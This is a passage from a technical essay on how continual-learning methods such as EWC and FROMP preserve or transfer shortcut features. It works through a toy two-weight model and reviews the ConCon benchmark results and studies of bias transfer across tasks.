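In fact, the penalty becomes the same as EWC's. Write $a = w_c-0.5$ and $b = 2(w_s-2)$ for the changes that each weight causes in the score of a wolf on snow. The squared changes in the two stored scores add up to

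$$(a+b)^2+(-a+b)^2 = 2a^2+2b^2 = 2(w_c-0.5)^2+8(w_s-2)^2$$

The terms that connect the two weights cancel, and the shortcut again gets four times as much protection. If weight decay is negligible, FROMP's kernel counts both pictures equally, and for small changes the penalty equals EWC's with $\lambda = \tau N$, where $N$ is the number of daytime pictures.

Old outputs cause trouble here even though Khan and Swaroop showed that holding all of them steady can reproduce the old training loss exactly. Their result requires weights at a minimum of that loss, where the model's errors on the exceptions balance its errors on all the other pictures. A memory that contains mostly exceptions upsets this balance. The old weights in the illustration are not at such a minimum either, because they represent a model that stopped training before the exceptions had much effect.

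### Will the memory contain exceptions?

There is good evidence that uncertainty can pick out exceptions. Pan and colleagues note that, for two classes, FROMP ranks examples in the same way as confidence sampling in active learning, where a model selects which examples people should label next. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022) tested uncertainty sampling with pretrained models on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The models selected far more pictures with mismatched backgrounds than random sampling would have. They did the same on another dataset with a planted shortcut, without being given any information about the shortcut.

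Preferring exceptions helps in active learning, because a person then supplies the correct label for each selected example. FROMP selects examples in a similar way but keeps the model's old answers, so the same preference can do harm.

The ranking can also miss exceptions to the shortcut. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that a model which has learned a spurious correlation may be highly confident and wrong where it has little data, so uncertainty sampling will not choose those points. In the two-weight model, a husky on snow ranks above a wolf on snow only because the true weight $w_c$ is slightly positive, and they would tie at $w_c = 0$. A wolf on thin snow, with $x_s = 1$, has a score of 2.5 and a $\Lambda$ of 0.070, so FROMP would store it before any husky on snow.

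Even if the stored pictures include no exceptions, they may still hold the model to its old weights. The wolf on thin snow adds the condition $w_c+w_s = 2.5$, which together with $w_c+2w_s = 4.5$ forces the weights back to $(0.5, 2)$. Any two stored pictures that combine the features in different proportions would do the same. The model can therefore trade one weight for the other without penalty only if the amount of snow always matches the animal exactly, which is unlikely in real photographs.

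### What the two weights leave out

A real network has far more weights than stored examples, so a few hundred old outputs cannot determine them all. The network could keep the wrong answer for one stored husky on snow while learning to classify other huskies on snow correctly. How far the wrong answer spreads depends on how similar the network's features are for the stored picture and the others. The exact return to the old weights is therefore specific to the small model, and the pull towards them may be much weaker in a real network.

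A deep network also has to learn its features. Suppose the score is $w_ca_cx_c+w_sa_sx_s$, where the earlier weights $a_c$ and $a_s$ pass on the two features and both equal 1. The Fisher value of $a_s$ is $\Lambda(w_sx_s)^2 \approx 0.17$, and that of $a_c$ is $\Lambda(w_cx_c)^2 \approx 0.003$. EWC therefore protects the weight that detects snow 64 times as strongly as the weight that detects the animal. Unlike in the last layer, the Fisher value here reflects how much the model relies on each feature, so it would be zero for a snow detector that the model ignored. This makes Lesort's argument stronger for the layers that build features than for the output layer.

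The calculations also use idealised penalties. They assume a quadratic loss for the new task and exact Fisher values, while van de Ven found that common implementations compute Fisher values more crudely. FROMP's penalty behaves like a quadratic only for small changes, and its strength is finite, so the stored outputs pull the weights towards their old values without fixing them there.

Finally, a penalty can permit the swap without causing it. If the night pictures show neither snow nor grass, so that $x_s = 0$, the gradient of their loss with respect to $w_s$ is zero, and plain training and EWC both leave $w_s$ at 2. With a stored wolf on snow, FROMP lowers it. As the night pictures raise $w_c$ to 3, the penalty keeps the stored wolf's score at 4.5 by lowering $w_s$ to 0.75, which is low enough for the model to classify a husky on snow correctly.

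In the two-weight model, weight decay favours the shortcut. The smallest weights that keep the old score at 4.5 are $(0.9, 1.8)$, which still rely mostly on snow. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Truong and Truong, 2026) proposes instead that shortcut solutions have larger weights than solutions based on the true features, so weight decay slowly drives a network away from the shortcut. However, part of its justification assumes that shortcut solutions have the smaller weights.

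Their experiments give a clearer answer than their theory. They added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 training images and tested the networks on images without borders. When the colour matched the class in half of the training images, accuracy was 78.2%. At 95% it was 58.5%, and when the colour always matched it was 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The networks needed images that contradicted the shortcut, and stronger weight decay did not help at 95%. Accuracy there was 58–69% at the weakest settings and 55–58% at intermediate ones.

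In linear models, such images can remove a shortcut completely if the penalty is weak enough. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) studies a penalty that pulls all weights equally towards their old values. As its strength approaches zero, training on each task moves the weights, up to a common scale, to the nearest point that classifies every example in that task with a margin of at least 1.

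Training from zero on daytime pictures in which the features always agree brings the two-weight model to $(0.2, 0.4)$. Training it next on night pictures with both animals on both backgrounds brings it to $(1, 0)$, which removes the shortcut. If the night pictures instead show neither snow nor grass, the snow weight does not change and the model ends at $(1, 0.4)$. Evron and colleagues also show that weighting the penalty by Fisher information does not always prevent forgetting in this setting, so a weak EWC penalty cannot be relied on to keep the old solution, whether or not that solution is sound.

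## What EWC and FROMP do when each task has a different shortcut

The two-weight model shows in theory how EWC and FROMP could preserve a shortcut. Busch and colleagues tested both methods on trained networks with their ConCon benchmark, in which the shortcut changes from task to task. With either method, a standard image network ended with near-chance accuracy on an unconfounded test. The two methods failed for different reasons, and in one version of the test even joint training failed.

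Busch and colleagues first posted the study in February 2024 and added FROMP that June. The version in the 2025 proceedings of ICML, a machine learning conference, has the same results for EWC and FROMP. It also includes a control that separates the effect of the shortcuts from that of training in stages.

### The ConCon images

A ConCon image is a computer-generated scene with four objects. Each object is a small or large cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. In every task, an image is positive if it contains both a sphere and a small cube, and negative otherwise.

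In each task, another property also separates the positive images from the negative ones. Every positive image in task 1 contains a blue object, and no negative image does. In task 2 the shortcut is a metal object, and in task 3 it is a large one. A network can therefore classify every image in task 1 correctly by detecting blue, without learning to recognise a cube.

The dataset comes in two versions, which differ in where a shortcut may appear outside its own task. In the disjoint version it never does, so tasks 2 and 3 contain no blue objects at all. This resembles a watermark that only one supplier of photographs uses. In the strict version, blue objects also turn up in tasks 2 and 3, in positive and negative images alike, where they no longer give the answer away. The rules for task 1 show the difference:

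| Version | Positive images | Negative images |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Sphere and small cube, something blue, nothing metal or large | No sphere with a small cube, nothing blue, metal or large |
| Strict | Sphere and small cube, something blue | No sphere with a small cube, nothing blue |

Each task has 6,000 images for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing, half of them positive. Another set of the same size follows only the true rule and is used for the unconfounded test. With three tasks in each version, the total is 63,000 images.

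Busch and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network that learns from pixels, and a neuro-symbolic model, which first turns the image into a description of its objects and then predicts the answer from that description. The first part of the neuro-symbolic model had already learned to describe such scenes from an older dataset, so only the second part learned during the experiments. Both models can learn the true rule from unconfounded images, though the neuro-symbolic model reaches only 80.3% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for ResNet-18.

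The methods that keep old examples could store 100 images. The setting is domain-incremental because the models did not use the task's identity, except for one method with a separate output for each task. All accuracies are averages over five runs.

### Which rules solve all three tasks

A little logic predicts much of what the networks did. Let $g$ be the statement that the image contains a sphere and a small cube, and let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be the statements that it contains something blue, metal or large. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on task $t$, and call the rule it follows $r$. The positive images satisfy both $g$ and $c_t$, so $r$ must be true for them. The negative images satisfy neither, so $r$ must be false. The task does not determine the answer for images that satisfy only one of the two. In symbols, with $\wedge$ for "and", $\vee$ for "or" and $\Rightarrow$ for "implies",

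$$g\wedge c_t \;\Rightarrow\; r \;\Rightarrow\; g\vee c_t$$

The true rule, $r = g$, satisfies this, and so does the shortcut, $r = c_t$.

A rule that solves the whole strict sequence must satisfy the condition for all three values of $t$. From the left side, $r$ must be true whenever $g$ holds together with at least one of the shortcuts. From the right side, if $r$ is true but $g$ is false, then $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ must all be true. Together this gives

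$$g\wedge(c_1\vee c_2\vee c_3)\;\Rightarrow\; r\;\Rightarrow\; g\vee(c_1\wedge c_2\wedge c_3)$$

No rule that uses only the shortcuts can meet this condition. For example, an image with a sphere, a cube and two cylinders, all small and rubber, with one cylinder blue, could be a positive image in task 1. Replacing the cube with a third small rubber cylinder gives an image that has nothing metal and could be a negative image in task 2. Both images contain something blue and nothing metal or large, so a rule based only on the shortcuts gives them the same answer and gets one wrong.

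In the disjoint version the second image cannot occur, because no negative image contains anything blue. The positive images are more limited too, since each contains exactly one of the three shortcuts. The condition becomes much weaker:

$$g\wedge(\text{exactly one of } c_1,c_2,c_3)\;\Rightarrow\; r\;\Rightarrow\; g\vee c_1\vee c_2\vee c_3$$

Now $r = c_1\vee c_2\vee c_3$ is a solution, and it does not involve spheres or cubes. A network can learn to detect blue objects in task 1, blue or metal objects in task 2, and blue, metal or large objects in task 3. It would make no mistakes at any stage and forget nothing.

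That rule is useless on the unconfounded test. If each object's colour, material and size are independent and every value is equally likely, about 94% of scenes contain something metal, roughly as many contain something large, and 41% contain something blue. More than 99% contain at least one of the three, so the rule would classify almost every image as positive and score 50%. By the same rough calculation, the disjoint training data determine the correct answer for only about one test image in twenty. For the rest, rules that fit the training data perfectly give conflicting answers, and the data don't identify which rule the user intended.

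The strict data leave far fewer images undetermined, but they still allow rules other than the true one. Busch and colleagues show that the true rule is the only solution if every image contains at least one of the shortcuts and none contains all three. ConCon meets neither condition. For example, a network could learn to answer yes if the scene contains a sphere and a small cube, or if it contains something blue, something metal and something large. This rule would fit the strict training data perfectly but score only about 80% on the unconfounded test. The true rule is simpler, so one would expect a network to find it when it sees all three tasks together.

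### The disjoint version

With ResNet-18, the final accuracies in the disjoint version were as follows, in per cent:

| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Unconfounded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 50.0 | 63.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |
| EWC | 50.1 | 60.6 | 100.0 | 47.7 |
| FROMP | 99.2 | 97.9 | 99.4 | 50.2 |
| Replay | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 50.1 |
| Cumulative | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 49.9 |
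| Joint | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 50.0 |

EWC learned each task almost perfectly when it was new, but later forgot the first one completely. FROMP retained all three. Neither method did better than chance on the unconfounded test, even though FROMP clearly succeeded and EWC failed by the usual standards of continual learning.

The errors suggest which rules the networks had learned. On old tasks, nearly all of EWC's mistakes were positive images classified as negative, as expected if the network no longer used blue. On the unconfounded test, the networks scored about 50% on both positive and negative images after task 1, roughly what a blue detector would score. After tasks 2 and 3, they classified almost every image as positive. For FROMP and the other methods that still performed well on old tasks, this fits the rule "blue, metal or large". Busch and colleagues offer this rule as a hypothesis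 because they did not examine the networks' internals, but it matches the scores closely.

FROMP retained a wrong rule, but this was not a fault in FROMP. Joint training had every image from the start and nothing to forget, and it still scored only 50.0%. Results were similar for the neuro-symbolic model, at 50.5% for FROMP and 50.7% for joint training. A method that only tries to imitate training on the complete data is unlikely to find the right rule if those data favour the wrong one.

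EWC failed in this version even though the tasks do not conflict. A network can learn to look for metal without giving up blue, as FROMP and replay did with 100 stored images. EWC ended with 50.1% on task 1, practically the same as training with no protection, which suggests that its penalty was too weak to matter. It may also have protected the wrong weights.

### The strict version

In the strict version, a network that still relies on blue in task 2 will be wrong about half the time, because blue objects are equally common in that task's two classes. The table also includes accuracy on task 2 just after training on it, because FROMP differs most from the others on this measure.

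| Training | Task 2 when new | Task 1 at end | Task 2 at end | Task 3 at end | Unconfounded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 100.0 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| EWC | 99.9 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| FROMP | 59.9 | 67.8 | 59.1 | 69.2 | 51.1 |
| Replay | 97.7 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 96.4 | 51.0 |
| DER | 98.7 | 52.8 | 55.5 | 96.5 | 49.1 |
| Cumulative | 87.0 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 88.8 | 72.6 |
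| Joint | – | 98.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 95.7 |

Like FROMP, DER stores old images and penalises changes in the network's outputs on them, but it does not use FROMP's kernel or favour uncertain examples.

EWC again behaved as if it had no penalty. The network seems to have used blue in task 1, then switched to metal in task 2 and size in task 3. After the later tasks, most of its errors were false positives, as happens when a network looks for metal or large objects and nearly every image has one.

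This is almost the reverse of Lesort's prediction, since EWC did not even keep the shortcut. A stronger penalty would probably not have led to the true rule. EWC can only find solutions near the old weights, which after task 1 belong to a network that detects blue objects and did not need to recognise small cubes. The rules that solve tasks 1 and 2 together all depend on the sphere and the cube, and the weights for them may be far from the old ones. With a larger $\lambda$, the network might have remained a blue detector, which would do well on task 1, badly on task 2, and still score about 50% on the unconfounded test.

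FROMP kept some accuracy on the old tasks but never learned the new ones properly, reaching only 59.9% on task 2 and 69.2% on task 3. Its average accuracy over the three tasks at the end of training was 65.4%, slightly below EWC's 66.0% and well below replay's 70.2%.

Busch and colleagues trace this to the borderline images that FROMP stores. If the old network relies on blue, these might show a cyan sphere or a partly hidden blue cube. Such images help define where blue begins but give little information about whether a scene contains a sphere and a small cube. A rule based on the shortcuts also cannot satisfy both the old and new tasks, so the network ends up in an unstable compromise. The results support the instability part of this explanation. Across the five runs, the standard deviation of FROMP's accuracy was 10.7 points on task 1 at the end and 8.5 points on task 2 when that task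 was new.

Penalising output changes is probably not itself the problem, because DER also does this and learned task 2 to 98.7% and task 3 to 96.5%, though it forgot the old tasks nearly as badly as EWC did. FROMP's low scores on new tasks could come from its choice of images, its kernel, or a penalty that was too strong, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

FROMP's results were more promising with the neuro-symbolic model. It scored 83.4% and 74.7% on tasks 2 and 3 when they were new, and it ended with 85.1% and 76.3% on tasks 1 and 2. On the unconfounded test it scored 56.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so its lead over chance is unlikely to be luck. EWC scored 50.1%. Joint training reached only 70.8% with this model, so FROMP covered about 30% of the distance from chance to joint training, while replay, at 61.2%, covered about 54%.

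Remembering old tasks can therefore help against shortcuts when the old data contradict the new shortcut. In the strict version, a task 1 image may contain metal without being positive, so a network that still classifies task 1 correctly cannot rely on metal alone. The disjoint version has no such images, and the same methods brought no improvement on it.

This only works if one rule has to serve all the tasks. Busch and colleagues also tried progressive neural networks, which add a new subnetwork for each task and use the task's identity to choose between separate outputs. With ResNet-18, these networks had forgotten practically nothing by the end, scoring at least 99.8% on all three strict tasks, but they scored 49.2% on the unconfounded test. Separate outputs let the network keep using blue for task 1 and metal for task 2, so the shortcuts never conflict. Giving a continual learner the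 task's identity to reduce forgetting therefore also removes one of the few pressures towards the true rule.

### The same images in a different order

In the last stage of the strict version, cumulative training uses the same 18,000 images as joint training, yet ResNet-18 scored 23 points lower with cumulative training on the unconfounded test. A small memory or a weak penalty cannot explain this gap. Busch and colleagues call the problem insidious continual confounding, which occurs when a network misses the true rule because the tasks arrived in sequence, though it would have found the rule if trained on all of them at once.

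The obvious objection is that training in stages might be worse in any case, shortcuts or no shortcuts. The 2025 version answers it with a control. Before training, the researchers shuffled the images across the three stages, so that each stage contained a mixture of all three shortcuts. The network still received the data in growing portions, but no stage favoured a single shortcut. These are the accuracies on the unconfounded test:

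| Training | ResNet-18 | Neuro-symbolic model |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, one shortcut per stage | 72.6 | 69.9 |
| Cumulative, shuffled | 89.5 | 70.1 |
| Joint | 95.7 | 70.8 |
| Trained on unconfounded images | 97.0 | 80.3 |

For ResNet-18, about 6 points of the 23-point gap between cumulative and joint training remain after shuffling, so these come from the staged training itself. The other 17 come from introducing the shortcuts one at a time. The standard deviation across five runs was 4.6 points for shuffled training and 5.8 for cumulative training. The 17-point difference is about five times its standard error, and it is the study's best evidence that the order of the shortcuts matters.

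It is less clear how the early stages reduce accuracy. By the end, the cumulatively trained network classified 99.7% of its training images correctly, so it had not stopped learning too soon. But it had overfitted, scoring between 85.9% and 91.0% on new images from the same three tasks, while the jointly trained network scored above 98%. One possible explanation is that the network started the second stage with a good blue detector and, when some images contradicted it, added exceptions to its rule, partly by memorising images, instead of replacing the rule. Busch and colleagues report the overfitting but leave its cause to later work.

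The effect also depends on the model. For the neuro-symbolic model, all three ways of presenting the strict data gave nearly the same result, and cumulative training scored only 0.9 points below joint training. Its descriptions of the objects were fixed in advance, so an early shortcut could not stop it from learning to recognise shapes, which may be why the order did so little harm. If so, the damage in ResNet-18 probably happens while the network is learning its features, and large pretrained networks may be less prone to it. The ConCon results alone cannot settle this, because the two models differ in many other ways.

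The order effect limits EWC and FROMP in a way that better retention may not overcome. Both methods try to recover what a network would have learned if it still had the old data. On the strict version, a ResNet-18 trained cumulatively, with the old data still available, reaches 72.6%, while joint training reaches 95.7%. An ideal penalty might beat 72.6%, since it doesn't in principle have to match cumulative training, but making a penalty a closer substitute for the old images gives no reason to expect it to reach 95.7%.

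### How much the results say about EWC and FROMP

The scores for EWC and FROMP come from one set of penalty strengths, $\lambda$ and $\tau$, whose values Busch and colleagues do not report. They write that they did not tune the settings excessively, because the models found good solutions in the baseline tests. They argue that the structure of the problem causes the failures regardless of the settings.

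This is convincing for the disjoint version, since joint training has no penalty to tune and still fails. It is much less convincing for EWC in the strict version, where EWC's results match plain sequential training to within 0.1 points in every column. The simplest explanation is that the penalty was close to zero, since a network that is almost always right, as this one was on task 1, can have very small Fisher values. But van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias found on Split MNIST that EWC does little for domain-incremental tasks even with a well-chosen $\lambda$, so a proper search might have changed the scores only slightly.

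The researchers did shorten training for FROMP, giving ResNet-18 30 passes through the data instead of the 50 used with the other methods, because FROMP got worse with more training. FROMP's low accuracy on new tasks looks like the result of too strong a penalty, while EWC's forgetting looks like the result of too weak a penalty. Pan and colleagues found that changing $\tau$ by a factor of ten made little difference on Split MNIST, but there, keeping the old answers did not interfere with learning the new task. Testing a range of $\tau$ on the strict version would show whether FROMP can reach a better compromise or can only trade one task's accuracy for another's.

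The memory was also small, at 100 images, which is less than 2% of a single task's training set. Results from GDUMB, which trains a new network on the stored images alone, suggest how little ResNet-18 can learn from so few. In the disjoint version it scored 64.1% on task 1, where spotting a blue object is enough for 100%. The neuro-symbolic model scored 99.4% in the same test, which may explain why stored examples also helped it more in the strict version. BGS, which stores examples balanced across classes and shortcuts, scored 49.5% with ResNet-18 on the strict version's unconfounded test.

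A larger memory should bring replay closer to cumulative training. It is not clear that it would do the same for FROMP, because the way FROMP picks images is also a problem. Comparing this method with random selection would have been informative, as it was in the original FROMP experiments.

Within each ConCon task, every image has either both the shortcut and the true rule or neither, whereas shortcuts in real photographs are seldom this reliable. ConCon therefore has no equivalent of the husky on snow, the stored picture with which FROMP did the most to preserve the shortcut in the two-weight model. It also lacks the kind of exception that helped plain fine-tuning in Lesort's experiments with coloured squares. ConCon is close to a worst case in this respect, and its results don't show how EWC and FROMP would do with a shortcut that holds 90% of the time.

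ConCon's results don't establish whether protecting an old network also protects its shortcut. In both versions, a network with no protection already ends at about 50% on the unconfounded test, so EWC and FROMP had no room to do noticeably worse. Detecting harm would require a second task that corrects the shortcut when the network trains freely, like the night pictures in which snow is uninformative. One could then test whether a penalty blocks the correction. ConCon never includes such a task, because each task that discredits an old shortcut also supplies a new one. Its results show that these methods do not rescue a network from a series of shortcuts, but not that they trap it in the first one.

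These results come from one true rule and three tasks in one order, all in synthetic scenes. Blue objects appear in under half of the scenes, while metal and large objects appear in almost all of them, so a sequence that began with metal might have gone differently. The researchers chose synthetic images to avoid the unknown extra shortcuts that real photographs may contain.

Busch and colleagues ran two small tests on ImageNet photographs, without EWC or FROMP. In the first, ResNet-18 learned six classes in pairs, starting with arctic foxes and jellyfish, which differ in their typical colours. Cumulative training reached 89.3% and joint training 91.7%. The second used 24 ImageNet categories in six groups, again sorted by colour, with four-legged animals and other things in each task. Cumulative training averaged 79.7% over the three tasks and joint training 85.3%.

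These gaps agree with the ConCon result, but they are weak evidence that colour was the cause. Neither test included a shuffled control. On ConCon, staged training alone caused a drop of about 6 points, as much as the larger of the two gaps, so a gap of this size might well have appeared without any shortcut. The tests also introduced new classes with every task, unlike ConCon, and had no test set in which colour was uninformative.

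*Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (Shah, 2025) addresses confounders that change over time with a statistical regression that is updated as the data and confounders change. The method reduced the forgetting that such changes cause and made predictions more equitable across population groups. However, the regression needs measurements of the confounder, so the method is better suited to known variables than to a shortcut nobody has noticed, such as a blue object.

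## How shortcuts spread between tasks as the penalty grows

Every task in the ConCon tests by Busch and colleagues had a shortcut. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) trained networks on a task with a shortcut and then on one without. They measured how much the networks still relied on the shortcut with EWC and several other methods at different strengths. They also reversed the order to see whether a shortcut in the second task changed the networks' answers on the first.

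Lee and colleagues call a task biased if its training data contain a spurious correlation. Bias transfer occurs when a network learns that correlation as a shortcut and also uses it on another task, either a later one (forward transfer) or an earlier one (backward transfer). Salman and colleagues had already found forward transfer in ordinary fine-tuning, where a pretrained network kept a shortcut even after training on data without it. Lee and colleagues expected continual learning to make this worse, because its methods are designed to prevent forgetting.

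### Datasets with adjustable shortcuts

The study uses three image datasets:

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Shortcut | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S | One of ten classes per task | Half the classes are mostly in colour, half mostly in greyscale | Task-incremental |
| CelebA | Whether a face is young or old | Gender | Domain-incremental |
| Split ImageNet-100C | One of all the classes so far | Noise in many images of one class per task | Class-incremental |

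Lee and colleagues tested EWC on the first two. On CIFAR-100S, they set the strength of the shortcut by choosing what share of each class's images have that class's usual colouring. This share rises from 50% at level 0, where colour is uninformative, to 99% at level 6. The seven levels are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so level 2 is about 63% and level 4 is about 79%.

The CelebA levels work in the same way. At level 6, a task contains 4,950 young women and 4,950 old men, but only 50 young men and 50 old women. In the two-task experiments, the faces in one task have their mouths slightly open and those in the other do not.

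### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

The main measure is the bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR). It takes the test images that a network $h$ classifies correctly, changes only the shortcut in each, and counts how many answers become wrong:

$$\text{BMR}(h) = \frac{\#\{x : h(x)=y \text{ and } h(x^*)\neq y\}}{\#\{x : h(x)=y\}}$$

Here $x^*$ is the altered copy of image $x$, such as a greyscale version of a colour photograph. If the wildlife group's network got 80 pictures right and swapping snow for grass made 24 of those answers wrong, its BMR would be 30%.

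Changing only the gender of a face is hard, so for CelebA the study uses the difference of classwise accuracy (DCA), which is the accuracy gap between the groups within each class, averaged over the classes. Suppose the network recognises 95% of wolves on snow but 65% on grass, and 90% of huskies on grass but 50% on snow. The gaps are 30 and 40 points, so the DCA is 35 points.

Neither number is very informative on its own. Removing colour also removes useful information, so even a network that never saw a biased task will change some answers. A network that labels every face young has a DCA of zero but is useless. Lee and colleagues therefore compare pairs of networks whose training differs only in how biased one task was, and check that their accuracies are similar. The accuracies were similar on CIFAR-100S but differed on CelebA, though by less than the DCA did.

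### A scale from stability to plasticity

The strength of EWC's penalty, $\lambda$, is not directly comparable with the size of a replay memory. To put the methods on one scale, Lee and colleagues measure forgetting, $F$, and intransigence, $I$, which is how much worse a method learns new tasks than plain fine-tuning does. With two tasks, these are

$$F = A(h_1,D_1)-A(h_2,D_1), \qquad I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[A(h_2^*,D_2)-A(h_2,D_2)\right]$$

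where $A$ is accuracy, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two test sets, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the network after each task, and $h_2^*$ is the fine-tuned network. If accuracy on the daytime pictures falls from 90% to 80%, $F$ is 10. If the network reaches 84% on the night pictures and fine-tuning reaches 90%, $I$ is 3, so $F-I$ is 7.

They then rescale $F-I$ for each method so that its lowest value is 0% and its highest is 100%. A low score means the method favours stability, and a high score means it favours plasticity. The scale works well for comparing values of $\lambda$ within EWC but is less reliable across methods, because a score of 50% may correspond to different amounts of forgetting in EWC and replay.

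The two extremes are fine-tuning, which has no penalty, and freezing, which leaves the old network unchanged and trains only a new output layer where the task needs one. Lee and colleagues tested online EWC with values of $\lambda$ from 1 to a billion and averaged the results of four runs.

### From a biased first task to an unbiased second one

To measure forward transfer, Lee and colleagues set the first task's bias to level 6 or level 0 and kept the second task's at level 0. On CIFAR-100S, plain fine-tuning had a BMR of 11.53% on the second task after a biased first task and 10.72% after an unbiased one. The 0.81-point difference may be noise. Lee, Jung and Moon reported in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023) that fine-tuning carried no lasting bias forward in an earlier version of the experiment on CelebA.

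The difference was larger with EWC than with fine-tuning, and it mostly grew as the penalty became stronger. The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't list EWC's values. The other methods followed the same pattern, including replay and PackNet, which reserves some of the network's weights for each task.

On CIFAR-100S, the colour bias carries over to the second task even though the two tasks have different classes and separate output layers. The network cannot reuse a rule such as "greyscale means wolf", since the second task may have no wolves, and it trains the second output layer only on unbiased data. The bias must come from the shared layers, which still process colour and greyscale images differently. In the two-weight model, EWC protected the snow detector most strongly in these layers.

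Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when the first task was only mildly biased, at level 2. The first task's bias made a bigger difference when the second task was also biased, at level 2 or 4, than when the second task was unbiased. They suggest that a network that already relies on colour learns the next colour shortcut more easily.

The results were similar with less artificial data. One test used satellite photographs, first from 2010 and then from 2016–17, in which the region (America or Asia) was correlated with whether the picture showed a recreational facility or a toll booth. Another used two collections of sentence pairs, in which words like "never" were correlated with the label "contradiction".

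### From a biased second task to an unbiased first one

To measure backward transfer, Lee and colleagues kept the first task at level 0, set the second to level 6 or level 0, and then tested the network on the first task again. The pattern reversed, and the difference between the two conditions was largest with plain fine-tuning. For each method, it grew as the settings favoured plasticity. A frozen network shows no backward transfer, since its answers on the first task cannot change.

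A stronger penalty therefore keeps more of an old shortcut but gives better protection against a new one. The two-weight model shows why one $\lambda$ cannot do both jobs. In the forward case, as calculated earlier, the snow weight ends at $2\lambda F_s/(h+\lambda F_s)$. In the backward case, it starts at 0 and the new task would take it to 2, so with the same Fisher value $F_s$ and curvature $h$ it ends at

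$$w_s = \frac{2h}{h+\lambda F_s}$$

The two results always add up to 2, so any reduction in one is an equal increase in the other:

| $\lambda F_s/h$ | Snow weight, biased task first | Snow weight, biased task second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The trade-off in a real network need not be this exact, but Lee and colleagues' results show the same pattern. No single $\lambda$ avoids both kinds of transfer. If the wildlife group knew which batches were biased, it could use a weak penalty after a biased batch and a strong one after a sound batch. However, the weak penalty would also let the network forget the useful parts of the biased batch.

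Removing the bias afterwards can also reduce accuracy on earlier tasks. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Issues for Continual Learning in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Lee, Jung and Moon trained a network on an unbiased task and then a biased one, and applied a standard method for removing bias. The method reduced the colour bias on the second task, but accuracy on the first task dropped sharply.

### When the second task reverses the shortcut

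Lee and colleagues used CelebA to test whether a second task with the opposite shortcut cancels the first. Young women and old men dominated the first task, and young men and old women dominated the second. Across both tasks combined, gender does not predict age, so it is a local spurious feature in Lesort's sense. They used replay with their largest memory, which was the size of the first task's training set, so the model should forget very little.

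When the faces were divided between the tasks without regard to whether the mouth was open, the DCA was 3.5% on the first task and 3.2% on the second. When one task had only open mouths and the other only closed ones, it was 63.2% and 44.5%. The network misclassified 172 of 250 young men as old in the first task's test set, and 158 of 250 young women as old in the second's.

Lee and colleagues infer that the network learned both shortcuts and used the difference between the two sets of faces to decide which to apply. The progressive networks in the ConCon tests could also keep a separate shortcut for each task, but they were given the task's identity, whereas this network could identify the task from the images. Even very good retention of the old data may therefore not remove a shortcut if the tasks look different, as day and night pictures do.

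### Colour and greyscale features under EWC

To check that the bias was in the network's features, Lee and colleagues compared the activations in the last layer before the output for colour and greyscale versions of the same test images. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ contain the centred features of the two versions, with one row per image, then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

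where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two sets of features have the same structure, up to rotation and overall scale, and approaches 0 when they have little in common. A network that ignores colour should score close to 1.

The EWC experiments used eight values of $\lambda$ and all seven bias levels for the first task, with fine-tuning and freezing for comparison. On the second task's images, the similarity fell as $\lambda$ rose and as the first task became more biased, with values between about 0.7 and 0.2. For backward transfer, the similarity on the first task's images fell as $\lambda$ decreased and as the second task became more biased, with values between about 0.6 and 0.3.

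The BMR shows that changing the colour changes the network's answers, and the CKA results suggest that the features are a source of this effect. Together they make a good case that EWC preserves the shortcut inside the network. The CKA results alone would not be enough, because a network can have different features for colour and greyscale images without using colour to choose its answers.

### Longer sequences

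A network can keep a shortcut through many later unbiased tasks. Lee and colleagues trained networks on ten CIFAR-100S tasks with only the first biased. BMR on the tenth task was mostly higher than when every task was unbiased, and the difference was largest at the most stable settings. When only the tenth task was biased, the bias affected answers on the first task, most strongly at the most plastic settings.

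Bias accumulates when several earlier tasks contain shortcuts. In sequences of five tasks, the researchers varied how many of the first four had level 4 bias, from none to all four, and kept the last task unbiased. BMR on the last task rose with the number of biased tasks, and it rose more when the method favoured stability. The test used learning without forgetting (LWF), which penalises changes in the network's outputs on the new task's images, so the results do not directly show that bias accumulates under EWC.

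Lee and colleagues included EWC in a test with two different shortcuts. The network learned to tell young faces from old in three tasks, with gender as the shortcut in the first, smiling in the second and none in the third. In most cases, it ended up relying more on both gender and smiling than a network trained on three unbiased tasks. Gender bias was strongest at the most stable settings. With EWC and LWF, however, the extra smiling bias was larger at intermediate settings. Lee and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty kept the network from learning the smiling shortcut.

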